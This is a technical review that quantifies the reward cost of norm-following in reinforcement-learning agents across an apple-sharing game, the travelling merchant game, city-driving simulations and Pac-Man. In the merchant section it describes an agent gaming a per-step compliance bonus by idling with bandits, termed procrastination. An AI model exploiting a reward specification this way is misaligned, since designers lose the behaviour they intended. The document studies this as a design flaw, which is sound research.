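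The researchers computed the minimum ethical weight for each agent while holding the other's policy fixed. With the five-apple box, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one needed 1.6, and the researchers applied 2.6 to both. The one-apple box required a weight of 2.2 and the fifteen-apple box 1.9, so the required weight did not consistently rise or fall with the size of the box.

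On its own, a donation breaks even at a weight of 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 (calculated here). The computed weights are higher, probably because donating also uses a turn that the agent could have spent picking another apple. The less efficient agent, which is also the poorer one, needs a higher weight before it will donate.

After 60,000 training episodes, the team ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each version. Without the ethical signal, the less efficient agent failed to collect ten apples in 60% of runs. With the signal, both agents survived every run at every box size, and larger boxes led to a more even split of the apples.

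The more efficient agent collects ten apples for itself, then donates to the box. The less efficient agent takes from the box until it also has ten, then donates whenever there is room.

In this exchange, the recipient can gain much more task reward than the donor loses. Donating ten apples loses the donor 10 points, plus whatever it could have picked in those turns. A recipient that reaches ten apples at step 200, when it would otherwise never have done so, avoids losing 1 point on each of the remaining 200 steps. The pair's combined task reward can therefore rise even though the donor's falls. This is calculated here from the game's rules, since the published results are apple counts and survival rates. An average over both agents could show a gain and hide the donor's loss, so researchers should report the change in reward for each agent separately in games like this.

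### Restraining bolts for the travelling merchant

The norms in the travelling merchant game are more complicated than the ban on throwing rubbish because they include deadlines, exceptions and conflicts. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni introduced the game in 2022. On the full map, the merchant starts at home and must cross to a market on the other side, passing several trees and rocks. It earns points as it does on the small map, but loses points if it unloads its goods anywhere except the market.

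Bandits attack in the dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them off, end the attack by handing over its goods, or try to run, which always fails in these experiments. When Neufeld and colleagues trained a merchant without norms in 2024, it took the route with the most resources and fought its way through the dangerous areas.

They then added norms with a restraining bolt. De Giacomo and colleagues developed this technique for safe reinforcement learning in 2019 and named it after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The designer writes each rule as a formula in a temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. A program converts the formula into a small state machine that tracks the episode and registers when the formula becomes true. The agent's state includes the state of each machine, so the agent can learn about rules that depend on what happened earlier,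 such as whether it has visited the market since leaving home.

In the original technique, the agent earned a bonus for satisfying a rule. Neufeld and colleagues show why this can fail for norms, using the small map with one tree. If the merchant earns *r* points for every step on which it doesn't cut wood, *r* has to exceed 103 to protect the tree. But if *r* is above about 60, the merchant earns more by staying with the bandits. It makes fifteen hopeless attempts to escape, collects the bonus each time and loses 50 points at the end. No value of *r* gets it to spare the tree and go to market. In their plain-language account, Ciabattoni and Neufeld call this behaviour procrastination.

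The normative restraining bolt instead uses formulas that describe violations, and the agent loses points when one becomes true. Idling without breaking a norm then earns nothing, so the upper limit of 60 no longer applies. To handle a permission, the designer adds a bonus that cancels the penalty when the exception applies.

The state machine also has to reset after each violation. Otherwise, it would keep registering the first violation and the merchant would keep losing points. A merchant forced through one dangerous area would then lose points whether or not it entered the next one, so it would enter it to collect the resources.

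### Computing penalties for ranked norms

For the 2024 experiments, the researchers found the penalties by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, in which the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm calculates the penalties.

The first stage is convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each state, the estimated value of the best policy from there, and repeatedly updates it using the values of possible next states. The convex hull version keeps a set of lists for each state, each with one value for the task and one for each norm. A list stays in the set if some choice of weights would make it the best.

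The algorithm then uses the ranking to select a target policy. It keeps the policies with the fewest discounted violations of the top norm, then the ones among them with the fewest violations of the second norm, and so on. Finally, a linear program, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear limits, finds the penalties *r*₁ to *r*<sub>*N*</sub> that

minimise *r*₁ + … + *r*<sub>*N*</sub>, subject to the target policy outscoring every other policy on the hull by at least ε,

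where ε is a small positive margin and every penalty must be above zero. This is the earlier inequality with several norms at once. For a merchant that always starts at home, the program only has to compare policies from that state.

| Norms | Penalties set by hand (2024) | Computed penalties (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of danger; if attacked there, hand over the goods | 5 and 120 | 2.9 and 67.7 |
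| Do not cut wood | 100 | 88.1 |
| Reach the market before sunset | 50 | not computed alone |
| Reach the market before sunset; stay out of danger (lower rank) | not tested | 15.5 and 57.5 |

If the two papers used the same map and discount factor, the hand-set penalties for the first pair of norms were over 70% higher than necessary, and the one for cutting wood was 14% higher (calculated here). The excess did no visible harm. But a penalty of 100 would have failed on the small map, where the threshold is 103, so a penalty that works on one map may fail on another.

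The ban on entering dangerous areas needs a penalty of 57.5 in one row and 2.9 in another. The rule about handing over goods probably explains the difference. Under that rule, a merchant that detours through bandit territory must either give up what it is carrying or lose 67.7 points for fighting, so the detour brings little profit and a small extra penalty is enough to remove it. The movement rules also differ, since the merchant had to keep moving towards the market in the contrary-to-duty experiment. In either case, the weight computed for a violation depends on everything else in the game, including the other penalties.

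With several norms, each weight is also less informative than it would be with only one norm, because the program minimises the sum of the weights, and a larger penalty for one norm might allow a smaller one for another. Readers can still treat the set of weights as sufficient for compliance, but 2.9 and 67.7 don't separately measure how much task reward the agent gives up to follow each norm.

The wood-cutting experiment tested a rule change mid-episode. At first, the merchant may not cut wood. After 15 steps, it may cut some if it is carrying none, and the designers represent this permission by a bonus of 88.1 that cancels the penalty. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood from the second and left the rest alone. It could adapt without retraining because it learns a separate set of estimates for each norm, and the designer can switch any of them on or off. A change may require solving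 the linear program again, but not recomputing the hull.

### The merchant that never leaves home

On the full map, the merchant can't reach the market without crossing at least one dangerous area. When the only norm was to stay out of danger, it circled near its home until the episode ran out of time. This was correct for the problem as posed, since it was the only way to avoid violations, but the merchant delivered nothing.

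Neufeld and colleagues got the merchant to make the delivery again by adding the sunset deadline and ranking it above staying out of danger. In this conflict, described earlier, the merchant makes the one crossing it can't avoid, skips the second and reaches the market in time.

Adding a norm increased the merchant's task reward, so the reward lost to several norms together isn't the sum of the losses from each. A team that measured the losses from the danger norm and the deadline separately and added them would badly overestimate the loss from imposing both.

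The higher-ranked norm, meeting the deadline, has a penalty of 15.5 points, compared with 57.5 for the lower-ranked norm, avoiding danger. The deadline penalty can be smaller because the merchant also earns points at the market. Those points offset much of the penalty for one dangerous crossing, and the further 15.5 points the merchant would lose by missing the deadline make the crossing worthwhile. The danger penalty must be larger because it has to outweigh the extra resources on the second dangerous route. A ranking determines which norm should give way in a conflict, but the higher-ranked norm does not always need the larger penalty.

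### What the merchant papers leave out

Computing the two weights exactly for this conflict took about 2.5 hours on one processor core, with up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies on the hull grows exponentially with the number of states, and every norm adds states because the agent must track another machine. *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approximate alternative for several agents.

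Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 merchant paper gives enough information to calculate how much reward the merchant gave up. The 2024 paper shows the merchant's routes but reports no returns, so readers can tell that the sunset deadline led it to take a shorter, less profitable route, but not how much less profitable. The 2025 paper plots task reward during training, along with the two penalties from the contrary-to-duty experiment, each averaged over 50 episodes. It correctly keeps penalties out of the task reward but includes no curve for an unconstrained merchant.

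The computed penalties only partly show how much reward agents give up. Under the earlier ceiling, the wood-cutting ban lowers the merchant's reward by at most 88.1 points times the discounted number of violations the unconstrained merchant would commit. The paper doesn't report how many trees that merchant would cut.

The missing baseline would have taken no extra work to produce, because the convex hull already includes the policy that is best when the penalties are close to zero. That policy is an unconstrained merchant that avoids violations only when doing so loses no task reward. Subtracting the target policy's task value from this merchant's shows how much reward the agent gives up, in discounted points. Researchers who use this method could report both task values alongside the weights.

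## Making the norm stricter in driving simulations

The 2021 driving study by Svegliato and colleagues reports how much reward an agent loses by following each of seven norms on three trips through a simulated city. The merchant papers do not report this loss. Some of the driving norms are stricter versions of others, so readers can see how the loss changes as a norm tightens.

### The city and its norms

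The car has to drive from one place on the map to another. City streets have a speed limit of 25 mph, county roads 45 and highways 75. At each place the car picks a road, then observes whether pedestrian traffic on it is light (an 80% chance) or heavy (20%). It then chooses a low speed (10 mph under the limit), a normal speed (at the limit) or a high speed (10 mph over the limit).

The task reward depends only on time. Turning onto a road takes 5 seconds, each 10 mph of acceleration takes 2 seconds, and cruising takes the length of the road divided by the speed. Waiting anywhere other than the destination takes 120 seconds. The reward has no term for collisions, so slowing down near pedestrians can only reduce it. An unconstrained car takes the shortest route at high speed.

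Svegliato and colleagues turned three moral theories into norms for this car:

- Divine command theory becomes a list of forbidden states. The short list covers high speed on any road, which they call hazardous. The long list adds normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, which they call inconsiderate.
- Prima facie duties become a duty to drive smoothly and a duty to drive carefully. The car neglects the duty of smoothness at low speed in light traffic. It neglects the duty of care at high speed, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, and this carries a larger penalty. The average total penalty must stay within a tolerance of 3, 6 or 9.
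- Virtue ethics, the view that the right act is what a virtuous person would do, becomes a set of example drives, and the car may do only what an example does in the same state. The cautious examples keep to normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. Another set, the proactive examples, avoids highways and places crowded with students, namely the school and the college.

| Theory | Norm | Trip 1 (%) | Trip 2 (%) | Trip 3 (%) |
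|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unconstrained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divine command | No hazardous states | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | No hazardous or inconsiderate states | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
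| Virtue ethics | Cautious and proactive examples | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Each figure is the price of morality as a percentage of the unconstrained car's value, so 20% means the journey takes roughly a fifth longer from the worst-affected state.

Svegliato and colleagues did not train these cars. They gave a solver the complete model, with every probability and duration, and it computed the best policy under each norm. The percentages therefore contain no training error, and even a gap of one point between two rows reflects a difference between the norms. (The exception, described earlier, is that a solver may choose arbitrarily in states the car never reaches.)

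### Cost as a function of tolerance

Raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 cuts the share of task reward the agent gives up on the first trip by about half, from 16.07% to 7.91%. The loss falls by more than half on the second trip, but by less than a quarter on the third.

The task reward the car gives up falls smoothly as the tolerance rises because the car can randomise its speed. In an example from Svegliato and colleagues, a car with a tolerance of 9 drives the first road at high speed only some of the time when traffic is light. A slightly higher tolerance lets it speed slightly more often. If the car had to choose the same speed every time, the lost reward would stay level and then drop whenever the tolerance became large enough to allow one more violation.

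The linear program also restricts the shape of the curve. Suppose the car tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the best policy for a tolerance of 3 and the best policy for a tolerance of 9. Its average penalty is at most 6, and its average return is halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for a tolerance of 6 must do at least as well, so its loss of return can't exceed the average of the other two losses. On the first trip, the loss is 11.96% and the average is 11.99%. The other trips also fit, with losses of 11.80% and 21.37% against averages of 11.84% and 21.59% (calculated here). The argument applies only to the gap from the start of a trip, not to the largest gap over all states, but the published figures are still consistent with it.

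Each increase in tolerance therefore saves no more time than the previous increase of the same size. The car uses its first units of tolerance where speeding saves the most time per unit of penalty.

The table has no row for a tolerance of zero, but other rows supply the figures. With no tolerance, the two duties allow only normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. A car with the long list of forbidden states drives in the same way, so the cost should be 21.13%, 22.35% and 27.92%. The savings from each step are then as follows, in percentage points (calculated here):

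| Increase in tolerance | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 5.06 | 5.83 | 3.62 |
| 3 to 6 | 4.11 | 4.72 | 2.93 |
| 6 to 9 | 4.05 | 4.65 | 2.50 |

Since the savings can't grow, the last row also gives a lower limit on the tolerance at which the norm would stop reducing reward, about 15 for the first trip and 32 for the third.

These tolerances can't be converted into a number of speeding offences, because the paper calls the penalties low and high without giving their sizes. In other work, a tolerance may measure something other than violations. Nashed and colleagues include a norm based on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks people to decide as if they didn't know their own circumstances. Its tolerance is the largest permitted difference between the car's expected reward and that of another driver in the same situation, once both ignore their personal circumstances,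 so its values can't be compared with the tolerances here.

### Two theories with the same cost

The long list of forbidden states and the cautious examples come from different moral theories, but the task reward given up is the same to two decimal places on all three trips. The forbidden states rule out high speed everywhere and normal speed in heavy traffic. The cautious examples rule out these and low speed in light traffic. A car trying to finish its trip quickly has no reason to drive slowly in light traffic, so the extra restriction changes nothing and both cars drive identically.

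The losses therefore depend on which actions are permitted, and the names of the theories add no information. Virtue ethics has the largest losses in the table only because Svegliato and colleagues made the example drives avoid highways and crowded places. If they had added the same roads and places to the forbidden states, the loss under divine command theory should have been 94.43% on the second trip too.

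### The effect of the route

The same norm can add very different amounts of cruising time on different roads. The next table shows how much longer cruising takes under the two lists of forbidden states (calculated here from the speeds, leaving out turns and acceleration).

| Road | Speed limit | No hazardous states | No hazardous or inconsiderate states |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 25 mph | 40% | 59% |
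| County road | 45 mph | 22% | 29% |
| Highway | 75 mph | 13% | 17% |

Svegliato and colleagues defined high speed as 10 mph over the limit on every road. An extra 10 mph saves far more time on a city street than on a highway, so a ban on speeding adds more travel time on city streets. If they had defined high speed as 10% over the limit, the ban would add 10% to cruising time on every road.

Of the three trips, the car gives up the most reward on the third under every speed norm, but the least when it must also follow the proactive examples of avoiding highways and crowded places. Adding those examples to cautious driving increases the loss by only 2 percentage points on the third trip, compared with 20 on the first and 72 on the second. The third trip may run mostly on slower roads, which would explain both results, because the car would lose a lot of time by obeying the speed limit and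 little by staying off highways.

In the illustrated trip from home to the office, the unconstrained car takes three roads, the last of them a highway. The car that follows both sets of examples makes a detour, taking five roads and passing a pizza place, a grocery store and the town hall.

The average loss from following this norm over the three trips is 55%, which isn't close to the loss on any single trip. Researchers who tested only the third trip would have concluded that avoiding highways and crowded places causes almost no loss.

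### Writing the same rule as a reward or a constraint

Svegliato and colleagues also tested how well developers could write a norm. They recruited seven experts in planning and robotics who knew the mathematics but had no background in ethics. The experts received a working model of the city and had to make the car obey two requirements on trips to the office from any starting place:

- On average, the car may break the lesser rule at most once per trip, by driving at high speed in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic.
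- The car must never drive at high speed in heavy traffic.

Each expert did the task once by changing the car's rewards and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance of the prima facie framework, in random order.

Every policy from the constraint version was optimal for the task and averaged exactly one violation. Most policies from the reward version missed that target, with some cars driving faster and committing more than one violation and others driving slower and committing fewer. The experts needed an average of 24 minutes for the constraint version and 45 minutes for the reward version.

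The way penalties work probably explains much of the scatter. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each violation, so the car speeds on any road where the time saved adds more reward than the penalty removes. The car may then commit three violations on a trip with three long roads and none on a trip with three short ones. To get an average of exactly one violation from every starting place, a developer might need a different penalty for each place, and on some trips the car would also have to choose at random whether to speed. With a constraint, the developer sets the limit directly and the solver finds a policy that meets it.

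The slower cars gave up time that the requirements allowed them to keep, so their reward cost would include the developers' mistakes.

Seven people is a small sample, and the test favoured constraints because its requirement, "at most once on average", is a limit that the framework accepts as an input. If the requirement had been to speed only when it saves at least 30 seconds, a penalty would have been the natural way to express it.

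### Early experiments with learning agents

A solver needs a complete model of the world, which isn't available for realistic traffic, so most agents have to learn. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) compared learning agents with and without an ethical signal on three tasks. Both versions use SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning, with a task reward that leaves ethics out. The ethical version also gains or loses points when its choices differ sharply from those in human behaviour data. In these experiments, the "human" data came from simulated random walks that followed ethical rules.

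In the avoiding task, a car moves faster than the surrounding traffic and can change lanes or go straight. It loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for each step it goes straight. Injured cats lie in some lanes, and hitting one doesn't affect the task reward. With the ethical signal, the car hit far fewer cats, while its return and number of collisions did not clearly change.

The rescuing task replaces the cats with elderly people stranded in traffic, and the car picks them up by driving through their position. The ethical car rescued many more of them, again with a similar number of collisions, but its return was slightly lower.

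Wu and Lin attribute the lower return to extra lane changes. A car can avoid a cat by using any other lane, but it can reach a stranded person in only one. Their explanation is reasonable, though a small rise in collisions could have the same effect. One more collision in every 20 episodes would lower the average return by a point, as much as two extra lane changes per episode. A rise that small would be hard to see on a graph.

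In the third task, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room of 16 babies, five of them crying, to fetch milk. The robot should comfort the crying babies by moving onto their squares and keep off the squares of the 11 quiet ones. It earns 20 points for getting the milk and loses 1 for each step before that. The ethical robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than the simulated humans did. Wu and Lin saw no significant effect on how its learning converged.

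In this room, the robot can behave ethically while giving up little or no reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, each 18 steps long, and some of them probably avoid the quiet babies. The norm changes the robot's route but doesn't necessarily make it longer. If the robot needed a two-step detour, its return would fall from 3 points to 1, a loss of 67% (calculated here).

All three experiments include an unconstrained agent, so they do measure how much reward the ethical agent gives up. Wu and Lin plot the returns, averaged over 150 runs, but don't give the difference in points. They also report each algorithm's best performance across the settings they tried, which favours the ethical version because it has more settings to tune.

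### Limits on risk in recorded traffic

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used much more realistic traffic. They trained agents on 1,300 scenarios from recordings by the self-driving company Waymo, then tested them on 75 others. The agent chooses a target speed and a position on the road, and conventional controllers steer the car.

The norm limits risk, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The ethical version is an equally weighted sum of the average risk to everyone involved, the inequality between their risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer. A selfish version counts only the risk to the car itself. During training, the algorithm adjusts a penalty weight to push the discounted total risk below a limit of 1.0, 0.75 or 0.6. A standard driver learns from the task reward alone.

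Li and Okhrin also tested versions of their method with parts removed. One version lacks the memory network that lets the agent use recent observations, and another lacks prioritised replay, which makes the agent train more often on rare, dangerous moments. The table gives the average risk to other road users in the test scenarios.

| Driver | Limit of 1.0 | Limit of 0.75 | Limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
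| Standard, with no limit | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Full method, ethical | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.071 |
| Full method, selfish | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.099 |
| No prioritised replay, ethical | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.165 |
| No memory network, ethical | 0.166 | 0.145 | 0.213 |

At the strictest limit, the full ethical method reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard driver (calculated here). The selfish driver achieved about nine-tenths of that reduction just by protecting itself, because avoiding crashes also protects other people. The risk to the car also fell, from 0.082 for the standard driver to 0.029 for the ethical one.

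Tightening the limit made the full ethical method safer, but both reduced variants posed more risk to others at 0.6 than at 1.0. This can't happen with an exact solver, which either meets the limit or finds that no policy can. A learning algorithm may fail to meet the limit, so a stricter setting doesn't always produce stricter behaviour. To study how the loss of reward depends on strictness in learned policies, researchers need to plot it against measured violations as well as against the limit they set.

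The standard driver would be the right baseline for measuring the reward cost, but Li and Okhrin compare it with the ethical driver on risk and comfort, not on return. Accelerations stayed in the comfortable range for all drivers, and only the selfish version of the full method had some mildly uncomfortable jerks. During training, the agents with the ethical signal reached similar levels of reward at the loosest limit, but this comparison leaves out the standard driver, so it doesn't show how much reward they lost compared with it.

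The reward formula suggests that the loss would be small in any case. At speeds up to the desired one, the speed reward at each step is proportional to the car's speed. A car at half speed earns half as much per step but takes twice as many steps to cover the same distance, so its total is unchanged (calculated here from the formula). The reward for progress also depends only on distance. A car that stays behind a cyclist therefore loses almost no reward, unless discounting is steep or the episode ends before the car has covered the distance. In the city used by Svegliato and colleagues, each extra second behind the cyclist would reduce the reward.

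Careful driving might raise the return, because this task reward penalizes collisions. Hitting another vehicle loses 10 points and ends the trip, so the car also misses the 25 points for arriving. In two of the four scenarios that Li and Okhrin describe in detail, the standard driver crashes. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulated rescue task with a penalty for crossing hazards, where a rule-following agent completed its assignment more often than one that ignored the rules (0.813 against 0.726). A perfectly trained unconstrained agent would earn at least as much task reward as a constrained one, so a higher return for the ethical driver would mean that the standard driver had learned its task badly.

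In a revised version from November 2025, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, Li and Okhrin report 25–45% fewer conflicts at matched rates of task success, with comfort measures within 5%. This is evidence that some risk can be avoided without completing fewer trips, but it doesn't measure how much reward a driver loses when it has to meet a particular limit.

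### Choosing between collisions

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, train a driving policy under two competing moral frameworks. Their agent faces a collision that braking can't prevent, and it must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The utilitarian framework requires the action that injures the fewest pedestrians, while their version of Kantian ethics always requires staying on course.

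The 200 scenarios are lists of numbers describing speeds, lanes and people, and each ends after one decision. In the main configuration, most of the reward comes from a model of human preferences, and the rest comes from basic safety rules. The model was trained on the choices of two college-age raters who compared pairs of outcomes. Mbrice and colleagues also define explicit ethical penalties, including a 100-point penalty for swerving into a pedestrian, but these are off by default.

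The Kantian agent learned to stay on course every time, which only confirms that the training works. The utilitarian agent chose the correct action in 42.5% of test scenarios when it learned from human preferences, and in up to 90.3% when it learned directly from the environment's reward. When it learned from human preferences, it never swerved left, although that was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios, so an agent that always swerved left would have scored 50%.

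Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties and that the agent learned this preference. But they also describe the preference model as overfitting to noise, and data from two raters can't show which explanation is right. The accuracy figures may not be directly comparable, because 42.5% is 17 of the 40 test scenarios but 90.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 40.

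These results don't measure how much task reward the agent gives up, because the experiment has no unconstrained driver for comparison and its scenarios have no journey that an ethical choice could delay. The drop from 90.3% to 42.5% is in how often the agent followed the utilitarian rule under different training signals. Mbrice and colleagues intend their module for a complete driving system that makes decisions over many steps. Researchers could then compare that system's journeys with those of a driver trained only for the task.

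## Finding where the lost points went in Pac-Man

Pac-Man awards points for several things, so a reader who knows how often each one happened can work out where the lost points went. Neufeld and colleagues, who presented their Pac-Man experiments at a conference in Lisbon in July 2026, give enough figures to do this. A reader can't split the loss this way in the driving study by Svegliato and colleagues, because its task reward measures only time.

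### The maze and three norms

The Pac-Man game comes from teaching material at the University of California, Berkeley. Its maze has 5 rows and 18 columns, with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. A ghost that touches Pac-Man ends the game, but eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a short time, and Pac-Man can then eat them. The game awards 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each ghost eaten and 500 for eating all the food, which wins the game. It deducts 500 points for losing to a ghost and 1 point for each step.

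Each power pellet scares both ghosts, so an agent can eat at most four ghosts per game. An agent would get the maximum score of 1,795 by eating all the food (550 points) and four ghosts (800), winning (500), and reaching a new food pellet with every step, which would keep the step penalty to 55 points.

Three of the norms apply one at a time. The vegan norm bans eating ghosts. The vegetarian norm makes an exception for the blue ghost, so only the orange one is banned. The hungry norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.

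The team trained 20 policies for each norm with each learning algorithm (DQN and PPO) and tested each policy on 10,000 games. The table gives the averages. The reward losses are this report's own calculations, and the figures in brackets in the violations column are for the unconstrained agent.

| Norm | Algorithm | Score | Games won | Violations per game | Reward cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
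| None | DQN | 1,490 | 84% | – | – |
| None | PPO | 1,498 | 85% | – | – |
| Vegan | DQN | 869 | 93% | 0.009 (3.71) | 621 (42%) |
| Vegan | PPO | 839 | 89% | 0.005 (3.64) | 660 (44%) |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 1,214 | 90% | 0.053 (1.85) | 276 (19%) |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 963 | 88% | 0.024 (1.82) | 535 (36%) |
| Hungry | DQN | 1,438 | 82% | 0.121 (0.65) | 52 (3.5%) |
| Hungry | PPO | 1,441 | 83% | 0.056 (0.73) | 57 (3.8%) |

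### Splitting the cost of the vegan norm

The vegan DQN agent scores 42% less than the unconstrained agent but wins 93% of its games, compared with 84%. Reporting only win rates would have made the ban look like an improvement.

The unconstrained agent eats 3.71 ghosts per game, worth 742 points, and scores 1,490 − 742 = 748 points from the rest of the game. The vegan agent eats almost no ghosts but scores 867 points from the rest, 119 more, so it loses only 621 points overall. With PPO, the vegan agent loses 728 points from ghosts and gains 68 elsewhere. It loses more overall than the first vegan agent because it gains less from the rest of the game, even though it had slightly fewer ghost points to lose.

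Most of the gain comes from winning more often. If every game that the agent doesn't win ends with a ghost catching it, the scores divide up like this (calculated here and rounded, so some columns are a point out):

| Source of points | Maximum | DQN, no norm | DQN, vegan | PPO, no norm | PPO, vegan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts | 800 | 742 | 2 | 729 | 1 |
| Wins and losses | 500 | 342 | 431 | 352 | 392 |
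| Food minus steps | 495 | 406 | 437 | 418 | 445 |
| Total | 1,795 | 1,490 | 869 | 1,498 | 839 |

The vegan DQN agents gain 89 points by losing fewer games and another 30 by eating more food or taking fewer steps. Longer training can't explain their better play, because they trained for 2.5 million steps and the unconstrained DQN agents trained for 20 million.

The likely explanation is that hunting ghosts is dangerous. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used an earlier version of the game and describe its rules in more detail. Ghosts stay scared for 40 frames and move at half speed during that time. A ghost that Pac-Man eats returns to the centre of the maze and is immediately dangerous again. An agent chasing the second ghost may run into the first, or reach the second just as it stops being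 scared, and the chase also uses up steps.

The unconstrained agent scores more by taking these risks. It gives up 119 points on the rest of the game to collect about 740 from ghosts. It loses roughly 32 points per ghost through lost games and wasted steps, which reduces the net gain from each ghost from 200 points to about 168. With PPO, the net gain is about 181 points per ghost. Both net gains are this report's calculations.

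### How much the designer decided in advance

An agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,795 − 800 = 995. The vegan DQN agent reaches 87% of this and the vegan PPO agent 84%, while the two unconstrained agents reach 83% of the full 1,795. Both maxima are slightly too high, since no route through the maze is likely to pick up a food pellet on every step. Still, relative to the maximum they could score, the vegan agents do at least as well as the unconstrained agents.

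The ghosts account for 800 of the 1,795 available points, or 45%, so a reader could have predicted a loss close to the measured 42% and 44% from the scoring rules alone. If the DQN agents played exactly as before, the loss would be 22% with ghosts worth 100 points each and 61% with ghosts worth 400. Real agents would adjust their play to the new bonus, but the loss would still grow with it.

The older maze is a useful comparison because it has the same 800 points' worth of ghosts but 97 food pellets. Noothigattu and colleagues put the maximum score at 2,170 with ghost points and 1,370 without them. Over 100 games each, their unconstrained agent averaged 1,676 and their ghost-avoiding agent 1,269, so avoiding ghosts reduced the average score by 407 points, or 24%.

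The extra food explains only part of the difference from 42%, since ghosts still account for 37% of the maximum in the older maze. The rest comes from how well the agents played. The ghost-avoiding agent fell 101 points short of its maximum, while the unconstrained agent fell 494 points short. We can't tell from the two averages whether the unconstrained agent missed ghosts or lost games. If it was poorly trained, the 24% figure is too low.

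### Ghosts that PPO could have eaten

The vegetarian norm should cost about half as much as the vegan norm, because it bans one ghost out of two. With DQN, it does. With PPO, the cost is nearly double DQN's, even though the two unconstrained agents score almost the same. Separating the forbidden ghost from the permitted one shows why (calculated here):

| Change in score under the vegetarian norm | DQN | PPO |
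|---|---|---|
| Orange ghosts (forbidden) | −360 | −358 |
| Blue ghosts (permitted) | +9 | −219 |
| Everything else | +74 | +42 |
| Total | −276 | −535 |

Both agents lose the same amount on orange ghosts. The DQN agent still eats blue ghosts about as often as before, but the PPO agent eats only 0.73 per game, down from about 1.8 without the constraint, and so loses 219 points that the norm allowed it to keep. Without that loss, and ignoring the extra danger of chasing more ghosts, PPO would lose about 21% of its reward instead of 36%.

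Neufeld and colleagues think PPO has trouble distinguishing the two ghosts using the list of game features it receives as input. Their results from combining the vegetarian norm with the hungry one fit this explanation. PPO ate 1.79 blue ghosts per game but also 0.40 orange ones, about 17 times as many as under the vegetarian norm alone. It seems to either avoid both ghosts or chase both. The penalty weights may also have contributed, because the team chose them for the vegetarian norm using DQN and reused them for PPO.

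PPO breaks the vegetarian norm less than half as often as DQN, but it also eats fewer of the permitted ghosts, which suggests that it complies partly by avoiding ghosts in general. Violation counts alone don't show this, so they make PPO look like the better agent.

### A norm that requires a profitable act

The hungry norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost, which already earns 200 points, and following it lowers the score by less than 4% with either algorithm. Unconstrained agents still violate the norm often. They eat nearly four ghosts per game, but they reach 100 points before eating the first one in 65% of games with DQN and 73% with PPO, so the norm mostly affects how early the agents eat ghosts.

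An agent that eats on every step passes the 100-point deadline early, with its twelfth food pellet, because each pellet adds at most 9 points after the step penalty. It can delay the deadline by wandering, since each step without food lowers its score by one point.

Under the same assumption about lost games as before, a slightly lower win rate accounts for about 17 of the 52 points lost with DQN and 20 of the 57 lost with PPO. The rest could come from extra steps, missed food or fewer ghosts later on, but the paper gives no total ghost count for the hungry agents, so the calculation can't go further. These agents still miss the deadline in 12% of games with DQN and 6% with PPO, and stricter compliance might lower their scores further.

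A loss of 50 points is also small enough to be partly luck. The paper averages 20 policies but doesn't say how much their scores differ. Its experiments with images suggest the differences can be large. In those experiments, a DQN agent sees two consecutive greyscale pictures of the game and the state of the small machines that track its norms, with the pictures replacing a list of features.

| Norm (DQN, images) | Score | Games won | Violations per game |
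|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,497 | 84% | – |
| Vegan | 837 | 88% | 0.001 |
| Vegetarian | 1,176 | 90% | 0.101 |
| Hungry, average | 1,260 | 65% | 0.139 |
| Hungry, best policy | 1,500 | 86% | 0.074 |

With images, the hungry norm appears to lower the score by 237 points, or 16%. About 186 of those come from losing more games, and the best policy loses nothing. The norm therefore doesn't force an agent to lose a third of its games, and most of the 16% reflects training runs that went badly. The average violation count may also overstate compliance, because an agent that dies before reaching 100 points isn't counted as missing the deadline.

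Reporting only the best policy, which scores 3 points above the unconstrained average, would be just as misleading. A fair comparison would use the best unconstrained policy.

The vegan result is much steadier. With images, the agent loses 660 points, or 44%, and gains 70 points on the rest of the game, almost exactly as with PPO.

### The penalty sweep

Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 penalty weights between 50 and 5,000 for the vegan norm. For each weight, they trained five policies and tested each on 1,000 games. Violations fell as the penalty rose, then levelled off along with the score. The search program picked a weight of 1,637.

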